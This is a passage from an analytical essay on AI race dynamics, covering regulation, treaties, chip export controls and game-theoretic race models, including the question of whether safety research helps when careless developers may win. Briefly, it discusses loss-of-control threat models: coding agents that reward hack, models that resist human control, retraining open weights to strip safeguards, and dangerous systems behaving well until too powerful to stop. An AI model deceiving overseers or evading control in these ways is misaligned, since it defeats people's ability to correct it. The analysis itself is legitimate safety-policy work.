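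This pattern makes commercial sense. Customers don't want a coding agent that cheats, so a developer has a reason to stop reward hacking even if it never thinks about superintelligence. It has less commercial reason to spend months checking whether a model would resist human control. Asia Society found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own, which suggests they will do little beyond what customers and officials ask for. So *b* is probably above zero for misuse but could be very small for the loss of control that most worries people like Yudkowsky.

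Open-weight models create a further problem because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A less careful developer could do this to a careful developer's model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the release of such models, describes uneven safety standards across the industry. To help in this case, researchers need safeguards that survive retraining. One candidate is to leave dangerous biology out of the training data, since it is harder to restore missing knowledge than to train a model to stop refusing requests.

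### If several developers arrive together

The calculation above assumes that whoever finishes first determines what happens to everyone. That is plausible in a hard takeoff, but in a soft one, a careless developer could reach each new level of capability first without getting control of the other developers.

If advanced AI arrives gradually, safety research has more chances to help. A developer could see a problem in one generation of systems and copy another company's solution before training the next. Safe systems that arrived a few months after unsafe ones could also help to restrain them.

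The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set out a simple model of this in a reply to Leonard Dung, who co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each superintelligence has a 30 percent chance of being aligned. If only one exists, humanity has a 30 percent chance of surviving. If there are many, about 30 percent are aligned, and if the AIs bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones end up with about 30 percent of the world's resources. Humanity then survives with a smaller share. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 30 percent of the resources to a 30 percent chance of getting them all.

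In this version, the order of arrival matters much less, and any research that raises the proportion of AIs that are aligned helps. But Cappelen and his co-authors give three reasons for doubt: the AIs might fight, the misaligned ones might easily destroy humanity even with aligned ones opposing them, and safety might make the aligned AIs weaker.

The last problem can be serious. If each aligned AI has only half the bargaining power of a misaligned one, the aligned share falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent (0.15 ÷ 0.85). Making a safety method less burdensome therefore makes a careless developer more likely to use it and leaves safe systems better able to compete. The three philosophers find these considerations hard to weigh, so they don't say whether one superintelligence or many would be safer.

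Another proposal is *scalable oversight*, in which people use an AI they trust to check a more capable one, and then use that one to check the next. This is easier if AI improves gradually, because each system is only slightly more capable than the one checking it. If one system jumps far ahead of the others, there may be nothing capable of checking it.

So far, AI capabilities have grown over several years, and several companies have reached similar levels within months of each other. That counts against the most extreme version of premise 2, though it can't rule out a sudden acceleration once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The same disagreement appeared in the 2008 discussion, where one commenter objected to thinking about AI as "win or lose" and expected a range of outcomes. Another replied that any future in which six billion people die was a loss.

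### Careless developers who ignore free advice

Developers who think the danger is imaginary may not use a safety method even if it takes almost no time or money. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the leadership of Mistral, which placed last in their review, consistently downplays frontier risk and sometimes dismisses it.

Researchers can get some precautions to careless developers by building them into tools that developers use for other reasons. If the standard training software checks for a certain fault automatically, a careless developer has to make an effort to avoid the check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread in a similar way, since companies didn't need to believe in the alignment problem to want a more helpful chatbot. This approach won't work for precautions that make the product worse, and a determined developer can always switch off the ones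 that are built in.

### Safety work that speeds up the race

The success of RLHF is also the best-known example of how safety research might backfire. Sterri and Skjelbred say in *Automation and Its Discontents* that RLHF and other alignment techniques were arguably crucial to making AI reliable enough for ordinary users, and so to its commercial success. That success brought in money, which companies spent on larger models.

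Work like this could make *b* negative in the formula. With the same invented numbers but no benefit to the careless developer, the safety work lowered the overall risk by one percentage point. If it also raised the careless developer's risk by slightly more than one point, for example by leaving less time before AGI arrives, that gain would disappear. When the careless developer is very likely to win, even a small increase in its risk can outweigh a large reduction in the careful developer's risk.

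Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defended that research in 2023. He thought that avoiding it would at best have kept people from noticing how capable the models already were, which might have slowed progress for a while but led to a more abrupt change later. This seems plausible, because a company with a powerful but unhelpful model has a strong incentive to make it helpful. But earlier investment can still shorten the time available for other safety work.

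The objection applies to some safety research much more than to other work. A method that lets agents complete longer tasks without supervision will help developers sell more agents. A test that detects whether a model can help make a biological weapon won't improve the model, and may delay its release. A researcher who expects a less careful developer to build advanced AI first therefore has good reason to ask who else would want her results, and why.

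### The doomed climber

A more unusual objection is that AI is extremely dangerous, but safety work may make the disaster worse. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Without it she will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up may kill her, so a kind bystander should refuse.

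Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen at some point. (They suggest counting anything directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

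People who make this case worry about safety measures that keep a technology from causing problems long enough for it to become more dangerous. They don't object to measures like sterilising a scalpel, which doesn't help scalpels become more dangerous in future.

One reply is that failure is not certain. An annual risk that never shrinks will eventually lead to failure, even if it is only 1 percent. But if the risk starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance of never having a failure is about 81 percent. So the first premise depends on whether safety can keep improving fast enough.

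Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can keep pace with the danger from AI. They argue that safety measures always rely at some point on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable the measures can be. Each further step towards perfection is also harder than the last, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. In their view, using AI to improve safety doesn't solve this. Even if safety and danger grew equally fast, danger would get ahead at some point by chance, and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

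These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can make ever more powerful AI perfectly safe, but weaker reasons to think failure is certain, because people might stop at a level of capability they can manage. Safety research would be useful to developers who plan to stop there.

Other people accept that something will fail and want to limit the damage. The three philosophers answer that limiting damage relies on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. They concede, though, that fixing handles to the rock might be a great idea. The climber would get higher and so fall from further up, but she could also grab the handles as she fell. Work on containing AI systems or shutting them down quickly could be more like handles than chalk.

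The argument also focuses on the first failure, which may not be the most important one. Cappelen and his co-authors describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but it still saves 2,000 lives if nothing can stop the other two. They accept this but reply that AI may be different, because an early disaster could frighten people into preventing a later one, and because AI that seems safe will attract more money and reach the dangerous stage sooner.

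Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's third premise fits badly with the belief that a careless developer will build AGI whatever anyone does. Withholding safety research keeps AI weak only if the developer needs that research, and this developer is supposed to be proceeding without it. Under a forum post of their abstract, one commenter admitted that his own alignment methods were open to their criticism, but added that people seemed to be "rushing in headlong" without any promising methods. If so, refusing to do safety research won't keep AI weak. It could still deprive the developer of customers and investors, so the argument has some force against safety work that makes products more attractive.

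Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and others mainly propose halting development, which is more like telling the climber to come down. The three philosophers themselves say their argument could lead to a ban on certain kinds of AI research or to limits on hardware.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related suggestion that preventing small accidents could make the public complacent and a ban less likely. They recommend using accidents to win support for a ban, but stress that they don't support causing any. Sterri and Skjelbred think it would still be hard to justify letting people be seriously harmed for a ban that might never happen.

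The break-ins of 2026 happened even though the companies had safety teams, which suggests that nobody needs to hold back safety work to get a warning. Larger accidents might lead to more than temporary pauses, but Sterri and Skjelbred point out that the companies involved could present them as glitches they can fix. The most dangerous systems might also behave well until they were too powerful to stop. In that case, people who had held back safety research in the hope of an early warning would get no warning and would also lack the research.

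## The case that careless developers are the reason to regulate

Most safety laws exist because some people wouldn't take care without them. Reckless drivers are the reason for speed limits, and few people think their recklessness makes them pointless. Supporters of AI regulation apply the same reasoning to careless developers. If a careful company can't slow down because a careless one would overtake it, a rule that slows both would let the careful company take the precautions it already wants.

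This reply accepts much of the opposing view. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause because its competitors could carry on, and that reason would no longer apply if they had to stop too. But the reply works only if premise 4 is false, meaning that some rule can bind the less careful developer. Whether a rule can do that depends a lot on whether the developer is a company, a state or an individual.

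### How a rule changes the best choice

Suppose two developers each decide whether to take care or to rush. The table shows one developer's results. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 8 | 2 |
| Rush | 10 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, a developer gains 2 points by rushing. So both rush and get 4 points each, though each would have got 8 if both had taken care. Promising each other to take care isn't enough to solve this, because each developer would still gain by breaking the promise.

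If a government catches rushing with probability *q* and the fine is *F* points, a developer that rushes loses *qF* points on average to fines. Taking care is then the better choice whenever *qF* is more than 2. With a 60 percent chance of being caught and a 5-point fine, the average loss is 3 points.

| | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 8 | 2 |
| Rush and risk the fine | 7 | 1 |

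Each developer now does better by taking care, whatever the other does. Both get 8 and nobody pays a fine.

If inspectors caught only one rushing developer in ten, the fine would have to exceed 20 points, twice what a developer could win by rushing. Many companies couldn't pay that. A developer that expects its AGI to make it more powerful than the government won't worry about fines, so officials would have to stop it before it finished building the AGI.

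No government can fine two rival countries, but each can promise to take care for as long as the other does. Suppose one of them cheats, the other finds out after a fraction *t* of the period the agreement covers, and both rush from then on. The cheat's result is

10*t* + 4(1 − *t*) = 4 + 6*t*.

This is less than 8 if *t* is below two-thirds. In a three-year agreement, a country wouldn't benefit from cheating if the other country noticed within two years.

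Signing can be sensible even without much trust. If a country keeps the agreement and notices halfway through that its partner is cheating, it ends up with 3 points (half of 2 plus half of 4), compared with 4 if both had raced from the start. If both keep the agreement, it gets 8. So it should sign if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that its partner will keep the agreement.

These results assume that cheating brings no lasting advantage. If six months of secret work produced an AGI that settled the outcome, discovering the work in the seventh month would be useless. An agreement is therefore easier to enforce while everyone is still some way from AGI.

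Karnofsky doubts that AI companies face this kind of dilemma, because some of those slightly behind would prefer a race to a general slowdown. A company that gets 6 points if both companies rush and 5 if both take care has no reason to sign a voluntary agreement to take care. A fine larger than what it gains by rushing could still change its behaviour, even if it dislikes the rule.

### Regulation, pacing and a halt

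In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy counted regulation among the most promising responses to AGI risk in the medium term. They suggested that review boards and public funding could promote "differential intellectual progress", which means helping safety research advance faster than AI capabilities. Some of the proposals they collected were quite detailed, such as Wilson's treaty, which would have created ethics bodies for researchers and a way to oversee scientific publications.

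They didn't expect much of this soon, because most academics didn't regard AGI as a serious threat and laws tend to lag behind technology. They also thought rules for AI products probably wouldn't extend to basic research. They were even more pessimistic about giving up AGI altogether, because they knew of no general-purpose technology that people had abandoned for good. But they thought an arms race was one of the worst possibilities, so they supported regulation, though they weren't sure what form it should take.

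By July 2026, many of the people asking for a way to slow AI development were building AI themselves. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but not yet to use them.

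The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but they didn't all think pacing would work. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called it extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and that Meta declined to comment. The statement is decent evidence that people inside the companies feel trapped in a race, but weaker evidence that they would accept a real limit, since asking for a limit is much easier than complying with one.

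Amodei made a more specific proposal in September. As Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains, he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

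1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
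3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

The order makes sense because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it. But evaluators don't limit anything unless somebody acts on their findings. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards together without waiting for legislation, which he thought could take too long.

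In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei models his proposed legislation on aviation regulation. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release if the risk was unacceptable. In November, he added a proposal for speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. Unlike a duty to publish a safety plan, these measures could stop a developer against its will.

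thezvi supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that they would have teeth. Companies write their own risk reports, and he can't see how to specify a report that xAI or Meta couldn't game if they wanted to. He also says the companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

Others want to cap training well below what leading developers already use. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4. Members would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer, and would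 register and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. People could keep using existing AI systems. Scher and his co-authors admit that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

Amodei and Scher's group both want rules that bind every developer, but they disagree about how to use the time those rules would provide. Amodei thinks careful companies can learn to build powerful AI safely while moving more slowly. Someone who thinks alignment will take decades would see no point in slowing development only slightly.

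### Companies

A rival company is the easiest careless developer to regulate. A company can obey every law and still be very careless where the law allows it. xAI and Mistral, for example, both failed the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment, yet they are ordinary businesses with offices, customers and bank accounts. People who say that rules bind only the law-abiding tend to assume that a careless developer will also break the law.

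Several laws already apply to frontier companies or soon will.

| Rule | What companies must do | Maximum penalty | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test their most capable models, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable by fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
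| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Nothing legally; signatories promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None | Signed in September 2026 |

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and Amodei groups it with the Californian and New York laws as transparency legislation. Such laws help outsiders see what a company is doing, but they leave most decisions to the company. For example, California's officials can penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework, but they can't block a release on the grounds that the framework is too weak.

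The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. Its fines can also be much larger. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is about ten minutes' revenue. A penalty that small will change a company's choice only if the company also cares about bad publicity.

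The White House accord depends entirely on publicity and goodwill. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord's main advantage is including xAI and Meta as well as the companies that already wanted outside evaluators. But in the payoff table, a developer still gains 2 extra points by rushing if breaking its promise carries no penalty.

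Voluntary restraint has sometimes worked in science. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and researchers complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants. Private companies didn't have to follow them, but generally did.

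Asilomar is a good precedent for a short pause among people who know each other, but a poor one for a race between companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The biologists paused some experiments for about seven months, hardly anyone had a product to sell, and the largest funder could stop funding people who broke the rules. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who mostly reward speed.

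### Will the work move abroad or the largest companies benefit?

A company can't always escape a law by moving. The EU AI Act covers any developer that offers its model in the European Union, wherever the developer is based. A company that moved its head office from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply to keep its European customers.

A developer could decide to do without customers in places that regulate AI sales, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from Europe. The more serious gap in sales rules is that a company could train a dangerous model elsewhere and never sell it. If the danger comes from using AI to build better AI, the riskiest system might be one that only the developer's own staff use. Rules on training or on the use of large data centres could cover such a system, but only in countries that adopted them.

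A developer also can't move a frontier data centre quickly, because it would need a new site, a very large supply of electricity and permission to import the chips. A law in one country might still drive some work abroad, but a law shared by the few countries with enough chips and electricity would leave companies with few places to go.

Another objection is that regulation protects the large companies already in the market. Suppose the required tests cost $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on the tests, while a company with $100 million would spend 10 percent. Treasury Secretary Bessent's worry that large laboratories could capture the regulators is reasonable, since established companies know the technology best and have the most lobbyists.

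Lawmakers can exempt small companies. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers that earn more than $500 million a year and use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The exemption protects start-ups that can't build anything very dangerous, but as training gets cheaper, a small careless company might be able to build something dangerous and still be exempt. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this, although somebody would have to test the model to know whether the law applied.

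Amodei mentions that people accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, but some of his proposals don't fit the accusation well. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and he says that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. His rules might still help Anthropic, because it already does much of what they would require.

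Regulation that reduces competition can still reduce the risk, because the unilateralist's curse is weaker when fewer groups can go ahead. But fewer people would then control a very powerful technology, a serious drawback for anyone who fears that an obedient AGI could help its owner take over.

### States

Chinese companies can be regulated too. Since 2023 the Chinese government has required security assessments before companies offer certain AI services to the public. It could probably slow its developers down, so premise 4 depends on whether China and the United States would accept a common limit and whether each could tell if the other broke it.

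Chinese commentators received Amodei's proposal badly. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei gave them some reason for suspicion, because he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while asking it to cooperate on safety. In Beijing, that may look like a request to accept second place.

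Beijing has been more open to talks than to Amodei's version of pacing. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in September 2026 Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. A few days later the two presidents agreed to a regular dialogue that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

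The dialogue did start. In November, Bessent said that the United States had "begun that important work", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and to warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents. Neither measure would require anyone to slow down. But a country needs some idea of how to recognise a dangerous model before it can negotiate a limit on such models, so sharing tests could be useful preparation.

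Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails. This is doubtful, because other reports of the Chinese account include nothing so definite, and the White House hadn't yet published its own account.

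It isn't clear whether officials held a separate working session of the dialogue in November, or how much progress they have made on the hotline. The investor Stephen Wu pointed out that the hotline's usefulness depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He may be right about the near future. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

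The Biological Weapons Convention is the usual warning about treaties of this kind. Its members had no right to inspect each other's laboratories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Moscow didn't admit it until 1992. In the formula, *t* was close to 1, because the Soviet Union cheated for almost two decades before anybody could prove it.

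The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had much better results. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries extra time to comply, and later paid for much of their conversion to substitutes. These measures gave countries a financial reason to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol.

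Members could also detect violations from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers and emissions soon fell, so the ban was still useful even though careless producers had broken it.

The Montreal Protocol's methods are an encouraging precedent for AI, but countries may have stronger motives to break an AI agreement. Manufacturers already had or could develop affordable substitutes for the chemicals the Protocol restricted, and keeping those chemicals gave countries no military advantage. A government that believes the winner of the AI race will dominate the world has far more to gain by cheating. For an AI agreement to work like the Protocol, members would need to share the benefits of AI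 with countries that held back and be able to detect a secret project early.

### Individuals and small groups

Premise 4 is most plausible for individuals such as the man with the warehouse of chips. The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui showed how one person can break a rule that most of his profession accepts. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to protect them from HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade implanting such embryos. A court later found that he and his collaborators had forged ethical review documents, and it sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime.

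The rule against implanting gene-edited embryos failed to stop He Jiankui, but it wasn't useless. Many laboratories had the same gene-editing tools, and scientists did not rush to copy him. He also needed collaborators, patients and a clinic, and several American scientists knew about his plans beforehand. A better system for reporting concerns might have stopped him. This is one reason to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, though such protection would not help catch someone working alone.

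Society could tolerate a few violations of the rule on gene editing, however serious they were for the children. But if premise 2 is true and the first uncontrolled AGI kills everyone, punishing its developer afterwards would be worthless, and a law that 99 percent of developers obeyed would only delay the disaster. So to stop individuals, regulators need to control something they must have before they can start building AGI.

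### What control of chips can and cannot reach

Large collections of advanced chips are the best candidate for this kind of control. Frontier training needs many chips, and their supply depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity, which makes it hard to hide from power companies and satellites.

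A short calculation shows why Scher and his co-authors chose such a low threshold. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would therefore take

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the proposed limit on a training run. A cluster of 100,000 would reach it in around seven hours. Somebody could hide sixteen chips in a spare room, but wouldn't get a frontier model out of them any time soon.

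A country can find a data centre without knowing what goes on inside it. The same chips can train a new model, run an old one for customers or forecast the weather. To verify a limit on training, countries would need inspectors, records of what the chips had done, or tamper-resistant devices that reported it. Each country would also want to protect its commercial and military secrets. Engineers haven't demonstrated a complete system that two hostile states would trust.

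Export controls, by contrast, restrict what one side can buy without requiring its consent. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures.

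The new rule responds to a gap in the old ones, which let a company rent a chip it isn't allowed to import. Smugglers can also carry chips across borders. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that Amodei supports, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. This would make smuggling harder, but wouldn't affect chips that China already owns or makes itself.

Export controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, told *Global Times* that the United States needed to address the frictions these restrictions had created. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but not if it regards them as permanent. A country has little reason to admit a rival's inspectors if it expects the rival to keep it behind forever.

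The biggest weakness of controlling chips is that developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If the first AGI needs 100,000 chips to train and this trend continues, the same result would take about 550 chips five years later and about three chips after ten years.

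Such a trend may not last that long, and better chips could shorten the time further. But the calculation suggests that controlling chips would keep AGI from small groups for years but not permanently. Scher and his co-authors therefore also want to restrict research into more efficient methods. This would be much harder to enforce, because a researcher can develop an idea on a whiteboard and test it on a few chips. Kurzweil's objection to broad relinquishment would also apply, because police would have to monitor what scientists think about as well as what they build.

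Chip controls also can't recall a model that somebody has already published. Thousands of people may have copies of an open-weight model, and they need far less computing power to modify or run it than its developer needed to train it. If such a model were dangerous enough to restrict, regulators would have to act before its release, while one company had the only copy.

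## Whether competition makes developers less careful

A developer might be careless only because it is in a race, though people who say that someone less careful will build AGI first usually treat carelessness as a fixed trait of certain people, companies or governments. Keeping careless developers out of first place helps if carelessness is a trait. But if the race causes it, a careful developer that takes the lead will come under the same pressure, and someone has to reduce that pressure.

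Most of the evidence on whether competition makes AI developers less careful comes from mathematical models, because nobody can rerun the industry with fewer competitors to see what changes. Researchers can use these models to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, but not to test whether the assumptions are true.

### A race without a reckless team

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race to build AI. No team in the model is more reckless by nature than any other. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

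Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the other teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. So it prefers to overtake when

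*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as *D*/*e* (or 1, if *D*/*e* is greater than 1). It has no reason to go lower, because it is already winning at that level. Armstrong and his co-authors state this result without writing out the inequality, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the same formula.

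| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*D*/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

In the second row, a leader that tried a safety level of 0.6 would lose, because the runner-up would get almost 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.3 by accepting defeat. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up would get 0.2 either way, so it would gain nothing by overtaking.

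Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same enmity, but only the runner-up's appears in the inequality. If the United States were ahead, how careful it could be without being overtaken would therefore depend on how much China feared an American victory. Treasury Secretary Bessent's fear of a Chinese victory would matter in the same way if the United States were behind.

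In this version of the race, the most capable team always wins, because a careful leader gives up enough safety to stop a reckless outsider from overtaking it. That weakens premise 1 as people usually picture it, but a leader with a narrow lead ends up almost as dangerous as the outsider it was worried about.

Bova and his co-authors studied whether companies could lower enmity by all promising to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If the companies value those causes as highly as their own profits, promising half the prize halves the enmity. In the table, that would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Bova's team found that companies would often gain by joining such a scheme, especially when the race was most dangerous. They acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to break its promise.

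### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that don't know even that. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, a team can easily make up for a lack of ability by skipping precautions, but ability matters more as μ grows. The table applies their formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

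| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams to a race usually raises the chance of disaster. The exception is a race in which ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with fewer.

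Information about capability is dangerous because a team can use it to judge when cutting safety would benefit it. Teams that know nothing about capability are never worse off than the others in the table. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the circumstances.

AI companies often publish test scores, so their race looks more like the bottom row than the top one. That doesn't mean they should be more secretive, because the teams in this model choose once and can't make agreements, while real companies might need to see each other's progress before they agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to produce more secrecy anyway, which they consider harmful because it makes public debate about the dangers harder.

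The model also assumes that the first AI settles everything, which is very close to premise 2. If several developers could share the benefits, losing would be less frightening and *e* would be lower. So believing that the winner takes everything can make developers careless even if the belief is false.

### When regulation helps developers and when it doesn't

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a race makes developers behave in ways that leave them worse off as a group. In each round of their model, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs money, and UNSAFE is *s* times as fast, but a developer that always plays UNSAFE has a chance *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Each round of unsafe work also carries a chance that others find out about it, in which case the developer earns nothing from that round.

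Some developers always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then copy their rival's last move. Over time, developers imitate whoever is doing well.

In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything a developer earns along the way. Call the prize 1, spread over the time a safe developer needs to finish. If both developers are safe, each gets ½. If both are unsafe, each gets (1 − *p*)*s*/2, because they finish sooner but may lose everything. Safety is better for the group when

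*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But a safe developer gets nothing when its rival is unsafe, and the unsafe rival gets (1 − *p*)*s*. If half the developers are safe and half are not, the safe ones do better only when ½ > (1 − *p*) × 3*s*/2, or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent.

| Chance of a setback | Better for the developers as a group | What they end up doing | A rule that enforces safety |
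|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | Does harm |
| 33% to 78% | SAFE | UNSAFE | Helps |
| Above 78% | SAFE | SAFE | Is unnecessary |

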